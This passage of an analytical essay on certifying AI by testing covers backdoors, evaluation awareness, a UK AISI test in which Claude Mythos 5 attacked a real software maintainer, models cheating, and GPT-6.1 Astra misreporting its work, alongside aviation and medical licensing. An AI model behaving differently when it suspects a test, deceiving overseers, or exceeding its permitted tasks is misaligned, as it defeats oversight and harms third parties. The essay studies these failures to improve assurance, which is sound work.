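A digital signature is a string of digits that only someone with a secret key can produce, but that any program can check. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes a model check its input for a valid signature, hidden for example in tiny differences between pixel values. If the model finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves just like a model without the backdoor. To find a triggering input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in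 any realistic amount of time, even with a larger test suite or a cleverer search.

The result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not imply that ordinary faults are equally hard to find. An attacker would also struggle to show a car's camera such an exact pattern of pixels on a real street. But a regulator worried about sabotage needs evidence beyond testing, such as records of who trained the model and what they changed. Examining the finished model may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of model, even full access to the model's workings would not reveal the planted behaviour.

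### Fewer conditions and more feedback

Supporters of black-box testing can accept that every suite has gaps and still argue that an authority can manage the risk by limiting where the system operates, monitoring it in use, and adding a test for each new failure.

Limiting the domain greatly reduces the number of combinations to test. If a company runs its cars only in daylight, in dry weather and on roads with good grip, three of the ten cut-in parameters become fixed, and the combinations fall from 9,765,625 to 78,125. A simulator could run them all. But the company must then ensure the car can recognise when conditions change, since rain can start mid-journey. The company also can't limit what other drivers do, so the 78,125 cases would still not have included what happened to the Cruise car.

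Monitoring finds problems that nobody thought to test for, and some regulators require it by law. The first sign of a problem may be an injury, whatever the size of the fleet, but a larger fleet reveals problems sooner. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a problem that arises once in a million miles would have appeared about 100 times. Five shuttles driving 100 miles a day each would take five and a half years to cover one million miles.

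Adding failures to the suite stops developers from bringing back an old fault by accident. Liu and colleagues designed their simulated traffic partly to reveal risks outside the set scenarios, and testers could turn those risks into new scenarios. But testers also need to withhold some variants of the scenarios from the developers. After the Cruise accident, for example, they might vary where the person lies and which part of the car hits them.

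Failures found in one company's system can also help test another's. Wan and Wang ranked their tests by how often other models had failed them, then ran them in that order on the Qwen models with new pictures. The first 25 tests found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65% to 68% when they started with the strongest changes. If driving systems share weaknesses in the same way, regulators could find more faults by collecting failures from every manufacturer and testing each system on the combined list. This would help least with faults specific to one program, such as the replanning error that left Autoware stuck at a roundabout.

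## Why general-purpose language models are harder to certify by testing

A self-driving taxi does one job in places its operator has chosen, but a general-purpose language model may draft a contract for one user and repair a database for the next. Its developer may have foreseen neither request. Companies also connect these models to email, web browsers and programming tools so they can carry out long tasks for a user. A model used this way is usually called an agent.

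### No fixed domain and no typical day

Autoware's operational design domain gave Liu and colleagues a short list of streets, speeds and weather to reproduce. A language model has no comparable limits. Its developer can tell users not to rely on it for medical advice, but users can still type anything they like.

Testers also lack an operational profile. The Michigan team could rely on recorded cut-ins because drivers will probably cut in much the same way next year. A developer can sample the conversations people have had with an existing model, but people find new uses when a model becomes more capable or gains a new tool. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 177,000 tools for agents to find out what people use agents for.

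Some users try to make a model misbehave. If one user in 10,000 tries a trick that works one time in ten, the model fails once per 100,000 users. If ten times as many people try it, the failure rate rises tenfold, although the model hasn't changed.

Test results are also harder to mark, because deciding whether an answer is misleading, or whether an agent did more than its user wanted, takes more judgement than deciding whether two cars touched. Marking only the final result can also reward the wrong behaviour, such as cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests.

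People can't read millions of transcripts, so testers often use another language model to mark them. If the marker misses a share m of the failures, then n independent uses with no recorded failure support only the bound

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − m))

If a marker misses half the failures, supporting a claim of one failure per million takes six million uses instead of three million. Estimating the share of failures the marker misses is slow when failures are rare, because people have to find ones it overlooked.

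A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools, any filters around it and how much computing power it may use. UK AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changed how capable agents appeared to be. A certificate would have to specify all of these conditions, and customers change them constantly. A narrow product is much easier to certify. For example, a hospital program that only summarises discharge letters has a domain, a profile and a workable pass criterion, much like the software that medical regulators license for a stated use.

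### Scores that don't carry over

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published tests and their answers. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model whose true accuracy is 70% scores 76% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI looked for this effect by writing more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match a popular published set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorising.

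Developers can also tune a system to a test without showing it the questions. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version adjusted for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, later found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch.

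Trying many versions can inflate a score even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would, on average, be about 20 points too high.

Testers can deal with both problems by writing new questions, keeping them secret from the developer, and testing the version that the public will use. New questions don't help if the system can detect that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response.

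### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even an ordinary machine can be built to behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. American regulators measured exhaust fumes by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in the cars checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, among other things. When these matched a laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

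Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test for years without finding anything wrong. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from instruments carried in cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

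The researchers found the discrepancy by comparing the cars' emissions in tests and on the road, without reading any code. But Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written code to detect a test. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no line of code to find. Exhaust emissions are also easy to measure on any journey, whereas an agent may misbehave only once in many thousands of tasks.

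### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

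Recognising a test might not change how a model behaves, so Bronson Schoen and colleagues also checked whether it did. They had trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions had fallen from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, its written reasoning more often mentioned that it was being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered this reasoning to encourage the idea of a test, and more common when they altered it to discourage that idea. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests.

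Agents can also investigate where they are. In April 2026 UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of its staff, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Newer models seem more likely to treat a situation as a test and make a real choice on that basis. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks for this in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the recognition had changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

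A model that suspects a scenario isn't real can behave worse or better than it would in real life, depending on what it suspects. If it concludes that the people in the scenario are simulated, it may treat an attack on them as harmless and attack more readily. If it concludes that testers are examining its conduct, it may behave better. Both happened in the British tests of Mythos 5 and other models.

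### The July test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

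The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the testers had invented the person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They started from the model's own summary of its work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. A simulator supplied all responses from the outside world, so nobody was at risk.

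With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 what it should do would have wrongly predicted its behaviour. Five of the six other models tested also often continued the attack after answering a direct question correctly.

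Anthropic got similar results for Mythos 5 in its own replays. The model began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The replays all came from one run, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 different simulated hacking exercises. In each, a model had a permitted target, and its earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when they didn't, the main reason found in their written reasoning. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

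| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
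| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared attacks but mostly gave up because of obstacles, so it might well attack where doing so was easier. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context window before the exercise ended.

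### Why a lower attack rate is hard to read

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but this may not be progress. They also suspected much more often that their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect the limits they have been given) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises such a test, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the others. The tester sees

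observed rate = ra + (1 − r)b

In real use the model will seldom have reason to think it is in an alignment test, so the figure that matters is b, its attack rate when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose one model recognises 90% of test runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 30% of the rest. Its observed attack rate is 3%. A second model that recognises no tests and attacks in 3% of runs gets the same score, although the first would be ten times as likely to attack in real use.

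Counting only the runs in which the model didn't recognise the test leaves a small and possibly biased sample. If the model recognises the test in 90% of 300 runs, only 30 remain. Even if none of those contains an attack, the upper confidence bound on the attack rate is about 10%. They may also be the runs in which the model was least tempted to attack, because a scenario that strongly encourages a crime looks more like a test.

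A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what an exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though its reasoning had mentioned one only 2% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share could be anywhere between the two figures. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. The newer models may be better aligned, and they usually gave the right reason for stopping, but a model that thought someone was checking its conduct would probably give that reason too.

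By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, and it might have held back if it had thought the target was real. But its attacks broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had shown in July that a model can be wrong about what is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

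### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies already use behavioural tests to decide whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model failed to meet the company's standards in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

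The same model was better at finishing difficult jobs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model gave up less easily, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. A release test that measured only completed tasks would have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra.

A failure like this is easier to act on than a pass. If a model deceives testers even though it may have detected signs of a test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better in real use, unless it misbehaved because it treated the situation as unreal. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, but its negative verdict is more believable because it had a strong commercial reason to pass the model.

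The results for Mythos 5 show how much passing depends on the choice of tests. Before its release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the British exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's assessment covered many other kinds of behaviour and may have been right about them on average, but that average did not show how differently the two models would act on a long, frustrating hacking task.

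### What outside assessors can see

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside assessors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With those alone, an assessor has to look for failures largely by trial and error and can do little to find out why a failure happened.

Assessors who can use the model's internal numbers can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it quickly shows a dangerous ability that it seemed to lack. Casper and colleagues also want assessors to have information from outside the model, such as how the developer trained it, how people will use it and what the developer's own tests found.

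Access to a model's internals can help testers estimate how much recognising a test affects its score, which they cannot do by reading its answers. In 2025 Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of internal activity linked to recognising tests, suppressed them and ran some of its tests again. Misbehaviour rose in some cases. The experiment gives only a rough estimate because suppressing these patterns may also have other effects.

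Developers worry that wider access would let someone steal the model or leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that assessors could work through a restricted connection to the developer's computers or at a secure site, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Those precautions would reduce but not remove the risk, and would be expensive for small assessment groups.

The British investigation shows that at least one government body now has extensive access to AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, and run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking. A few of them studied unedited transcripts with Anthropic's staff, and the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for its own review.

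They still lacked detailed information about training. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, which would explain why its errors about the maintainer always favoured carrying on, but they describe their evidence as fairly indirect. Anthropic could investigate this more directly than an outsider, who could only infer it from behaviour. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because the cause affects whether a fix for hacking exercises would also work for other long tasks.

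### Realistic tests and records of real use

Supporters of black-box testing can reply that Volkswagen's emissions-test cheating failed as soon as someone tested the cars under realistic conditions. Similarly, a model can't behave differently in tests if it can't distinguish them from real use.

This argument can be made exact. Suppose testers match their tests to real tasks of the same kind, and let D be the model's best possible score at telling them apart, measured as the share of tests it correctly labels as tests minus the share of real tasks it wrongly labels as tests. Any difference in how the model behaves has to depend on differences it can detect, so

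|attack rate in tests − attack rate in real use| ≤ D

If the best a model can do is label 60% of tests correctly while mislabelling 50% of real tasks as tests, D is 10 percentage points. A model that never attacked in those tests would then attack in at most 10% of the real tasks. For a model that scores 0.83, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, D is at least 40 points, so the bound is nearly useless.

Better tests can therefore support claims about common failures, but not about very rare ones, because nobody could show that D is below one in a million. Testers also can't be sure they have measured D properly, since a model may be able to detect more than its answers show.

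Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The July test was realistic partly because the model could reach the real internet, which is how it came to target a real person. The institute's hacking tests no longer include internet access as standard, but a simulated internet gives a model more clues that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often.

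Records of real use avoid much of this difficulty. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in only 0.76% of internal use. Records also contain the long, messy tasks that testers struggle to invent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only after a 24-hour review, while the company was monitoring its own staff's use of the model. The institute wants companies to release models in stages, monitor them live and renew their authorisation regularly.

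Someone still has to notice the failures in the records. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing similar or worse. This is reassuring about conduct that leaves obvious traces, such as web addresses.

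Bad conduct is harder to detect when it comes with a plausible excuse. In one of those incidents, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An exhaust sensor can't be misled this way because it doesn't rely on explanations. A monitor that checked an agent's actions against its permissions, without relying on the agent's explanation, would be more like an exhaust sensor, but the user or the company would have to state those permissions clearly enough to check against.

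## What pilot qualification can and cannot justify

In 2020 Mark Roboff, who then chaired a committee on AI in aviation at the engineering body SAE, suggested approving AI for aircraft much as human pilots are approved. Roboff wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety* that examiners rely on flight school, ground school and the check ride, a test flight with an examiner. They don't wire up a pilot's head and read the neurons, and they couldn't interpret the readings if they did. Roboff compared ground school to a neural network's training data, which has to represent the real world, and the check ride to tests in simulators.

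Airline flying is very safe, so pilot qualification is a reasonable model to consider, but the check ride is a small part of it.

### What an airline pilot has to do

American rules for the captain of an airline jet look roughly like this:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Medical fitness | An examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40 |
| Theory | A written test, after at least 30 hours in a classroom and 10 in simulators |
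| Experience | Usually at least 1,500 hours as a pilot |
| Practical test | Oral questions, then set manoeuvres in an aircraft or simulator |
| Type rating | Separate training and a test for each type of jet |
| Supervised flying | Normally 25 hours on the airline's own flights, with a check pilot |
| Recurrent checks | A yearly test of flying skills, another check or simulator session about six months later, and a yearly check on an ordinary flight |

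The 1,500 hours must include 500 of cross-country flying and 100 at night, according to Angle of Attack's online guide to the regulations (*§ 61.159 — Aeronautical Experience*). Helicopter pilots need 1,200 hours (*§ 61.161 Aeronautical experience* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its rules). Candidates must meet the eligibility, knowledge and experience requirements before they take the practical test (eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency*).

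The examiner grades the candidate's flying against published tolerances. In a steep turn, for example, the candidate banks at about 45 degrees and must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed.

This is a tiny statistical sample. If the examiner marks 30 manoeuvres and the candidate passes them all, the calculation used for the Tesla's ten track cases rules out only failure rates above about 10% per manoeuvre. The 1,500 hours are stronger evidence, but even if they were accident-free, the 3/p rule supports only a claim of fewer than one accident per 500 hours. Airline pilots' actual accident rate is far lower.

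Regulators can trust pilot qualification anyway, because many thousands of people have qualified and their later accident record is public. A new pilot has similar training and the same kind of brain, so the record of earlier pilots is good evidence about the new one. The first AI system to pass the same test would have no such predecessors.

### What the examiner can take for granted

A short test works for human pilots because the examiner can rely on the perception, common sense and fear of injury they bring with them. An examiner never checks whether a candidate would land on a runway with a cow on it, because anyone who has reached the check ride can recognise a cow, knows roughly what would happen if an aircraft hit one, and doesn't want to die. A machine can pass the same test without that perception, common sense or fear.

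*Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, raises a related problem with proposals to license the parts of a system that replace a human operator. Licensing rules for people often include a minimum age, meant to ensure some maturity, and an apprenticeship that can last years. Some candidates drop out because they can't cope with chaotic situations. Goodloe points out that nobody understands very well which life experiences make someone mature enough, or exactly what a mentor is assessing. This makes it hard to design an equivalent for a machine.

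These assumptions sometimes fail for people too. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden an illness from the airline deliberately flew his plane into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Pilots also get tired, and a few turn up drunk. A computer has none of these problems, but it may have others that no examiner has learned to look for.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves training simulators after comparing them with data from the real aircraft. A pilot can learn from a simulator even if the runway looks slightly artificial, because people recognise a runway in either form. A neural network may not, so the approval is weak evidence that it will behave the same way in the simulator and in the air.

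In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds runway signs in camera images. They trained it mainly on pictures from a flight simulator, and selected 500 pictures from four airports. On simulated pictures held back from training, the network's average precision was above 99%. For a more realistic test, they took about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. With one sign per frame, it would take 59 frames without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the network met the team's own target of 95%. They later used the video frames for further training, so a final test would need new ones.

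### A helicopter that chose where to land

Costello, Jewell and Xu came close to trying Roboff's idea in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*. They studied test flights of a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose the landing sites, and asked whether the US Navy's usual methods would have justified approving that software. The software followed rules that engineers had programmed and used a laser scanner to map the ground. A safety pilot was always on board.

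The first six flights, in the winter of 2017–18, were scripted. The software had to find level ground, avoid equipment cases the testers had put out, and abandon the landing when someone drove a golf cart into its path. It made 33 landings, and the safety pilot never had to abort one for breaking the requirements. Costello and colleagues had set the pass mark at 25, so they concluded that the software would have gone on to the next stage.

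That spring it flew supplies to Marines on exercise in the Californian desert, making 46 landings in 15 flights. The Marines chose the locations for their own convenience. The question was now whether the software made the decisions a qualified helicopter commander would make.

The software often landed the helicopter safely, including in a dust cloud that the safety pilot considered a full brownout, in which the crew can't see the ground. But at one site the Marines had laid out sandbags to show where the helicopter should land, and the software treated them as obstacles and picked somewhere else. At another site it found too many bushes to land, although a pilot would have known that some of them didn't matter. The safety pilot took over and landed by hand because the Marines needed the water on board.

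Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders. The officers all agreed that the software did not meet their standard. They objected to its judgement, although none of its decisions would have been unsafe. For example, it tended to accept the first adequate site when a good pilot would keep looking for a better one.

The study's tests exposed the weakness, which is encouraging in one respect for black-box testing, but they did so only in the unscripted flights. An earlier hint came when the software chose two spots that met every requirement but were too close to a road or to people on the ground. The pilot overruled it, and neither case counted as a failure.

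The verdict also depended heavily on opinion. One pilot flew every flight, and "what a good commander would do" is a hard standard for a developer to design for. Costello and colleagues compare this to the 1920s and 1930s, when engineers doubted that they could set objective standards for how an aircraft should handle. Engineers later developed a ten-point scale on which test pilots rate handling. Several pilots could rate a machine's decisions in a similar way, which would at least show how much the pilots disagreed.

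Costello and colleagues suggest letting such software act freely only within fixed limits, based on the checklist pilots use to assess a landing site's size, slope and wind. When the software reached a limit, it would switch to some known behaviour. This should prevent many dangerous landings, but it wouldn't have helped with the sandbags, because the software had already chosen a safe place to land.

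The engineers could at least see why the software rejected the bushes, because they had programmed it to treat anything over 11 inches high as an obstacle. A neural network would have had no such rule for them to correct.

### The same candidate in every cockpit

A program can be tested far more extensively than a pilot. A simulator can run it through a million engine failures, varying the weather each time, and fatigue won't affect its performance.

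Copies of a program can also pool their experience. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would give a single program three million hours in a year. If it never failed, the 3/p rule would support a claim of one failure per million hours. That record would still be a thousand times too short for the billion-hour requirement, but it is far longer than any human pilot's. An American airline pilot may fly no more than 1,000 hours a year, and even 20,000 hours without a failure would support a claim of only one failure per 6,700 hours.

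The disadvantage is that every copy has the same faults. Suppose 1% of candidates who pass have a serious weakness that the test missed. Among 1,000 human pilots, about ten will have one. With 1,000 copies of one program, there is a 99% chance that none has such a weakness and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a regulator can tolerate ten weak pilots much more easily than a fleet whose aircraft may all fail in the same storm.

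A second pilot also gives less protection if it is a copy of the first. If one human pilot in 100 has a particular weakness, and pilots' weaknesses are independent, both pilots in a cockpit will have it on about one flight in 10,000. If a program has the same one in 100 chance of having the weakness, the chance that two copies of it both have the weakness is still one in 100.

Updates weaken the comparison with pilots. A pilot who attends a refresher course is still the same pilot and is unlikely to have forgotten how to land in a crosswind, but a new version of a network may have lost an ability that the old one had. The regulator can rerun the simulated tests more easily on a network than on a person, but the hours flown by the old version no longer count in full as evidence.

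### How aviation approves ordinary software

Aviation regulators require more than a check ride to approve conventional flight software. They rely on design assurance, meaning evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked it. The main guidance is DO-178C, which the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept. It is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm.

Dmitriev and colleagues imagined three uses for their runway-sign network, which show how the level depends on the job:

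| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Use of the sign reader | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | No requirement |
| C | Major | Brakes if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign | Every statement |
| B | Hazardous | Guides a pilotless aircraft on the ground (B or A, depending on the aircraft) | Every outcome of every decision as well |
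| A | Catastrophic | As for B | Also every condition, shown to affect the decision by itself |

The last column describes structural coverage. Suppose a conventional program brakes when the aircraft is within a certain speed range, the sign forbids entry, and the pilot has not reacted. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough at level A: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. Only the first should make the aircraft brake, which shows that each condition matters.

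Engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to a requirement. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. This lets engineers look for unintended behaviour directly, without waiting for it to appear in flight.

Design assurance can't make software safe if its requirements are bad. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as Boeing had designed it to, and two crashes killed 346 people. Following DO-178C also doesn't measure a failure rate. The main reason to trust the standard is that aircraft with software developed this way have a good safety record, which is similar to the reason to trust pilot training.

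### Why neural networks don't fit

Structural coverage is nearly meaningless for a neural network. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, but a typical network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so even a photograph of a blank wall would run almost all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) notes that a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

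Tracing doesn't work either, because engineers can trace the requirement that the system find runway signs to the network as a whole, but they can't say what any one weight contributes. Goodloe thinks the deeper problem is that for many tasks nobody can write a precise requirement. A developer may have gigabytes of bird photographs and still be unable to specify what makes something a hummingbird.

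Dmitriev and colleagues found that their network could meet the level D objectives, but they found gaps at the higher levels. The level D result isn't very surprising, because those objectives consist mostly of testing against the overall requirements and don't include structural coverage.

Goodloe would therefore start with tasks that engineers can specify. The aerospace company Collins has chosen one such task, recommending cruising altitudes, for a small network. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so testers should be able to work out the right answer and compare it with the network's. The FAA has agreed on how Collins can show that the network complies with FAA rules. The agreement is a modest precedent because the software is level D and the pilot makes the decision. Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the agreement, works for Collins.

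The FAA has also supported a broader, three-part test. Developers must show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied this test to a network that recognises which coloured lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. Although the task was simple, the test helped them find several weaknesses in the argument that their system was safe.

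### The draft standard for learned systems

Roboff's committee is working with EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, on a standard that would fill the gap. SAE calls the draft ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Under the version Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers would still follow DO-178C for the ordinary code but add a separate process for the learned part.

The developers would first define what the learned part has to do. They would then set quality rules for the data and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing. After training, they would check that the model meets its requirements, then that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as on the machine where they trained it. A network may lose accuracy, for example, if the aircraft's chip stores its numbers less precisely.

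This resembles Roboff's ground school more than the check ride. The FAA has objected that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished model too little. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data covers the valid inputs, and then show that the model meets them. The objection is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network.

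The FAA does not accept the whole pilot analogy. One principle in its 2024 plan for AI is to avoid treating AI as a person. Designers and developers remain accountable, and they must show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them.

The draft's scope is also much narrower than Roboff's article might suggest. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as software that replaces the pilot.

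Roboff hoped to have a way to certify AI by the autumn of 2022. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments and aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 instead. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EASA has not waited for the final version and cited the draft in its first proposal for AI rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

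### Licensing AI to practise medicine

In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel took the licensing idea further, proposing to regulate generative AI for clinical use more like a doctor than a device. A program that will discuss any symptom has no single intended use, so it is awkward to approve for one. Under their plan, it would instead go through training, examinations and supervised work, then regular retesting.

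A bill that David Schweikert introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it. The program would still need the usual approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

Language models have been getting passing scores on medical licensing questions for years, but Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford showed that this can mean little when people use the models for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. On their own, the three models tested identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. The models are now old, but the gap arose largely in the conversation between person and machine. Written examinations don't test that conversation,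 whereas medical students have to practise on patients before getting a licence.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot scheme closer to supervised practice, in which a program from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program works alone. If they find no serious errors, the 3/p rule gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of serious errors, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. Checking 250 renewals is enough to catch a program that is often wrong, but not one that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients.

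A licence can also be used to discipline people. A doctor who might lose it has a strong reason to be careful, but with a program the threat has to influence the company responsible for it. Suspending a program also takes it away from every patient at once, so a state may hesitate to do so over a mistake for which it would readily suspend one doctor.

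## How vehicle regulators combine tests with other evidence

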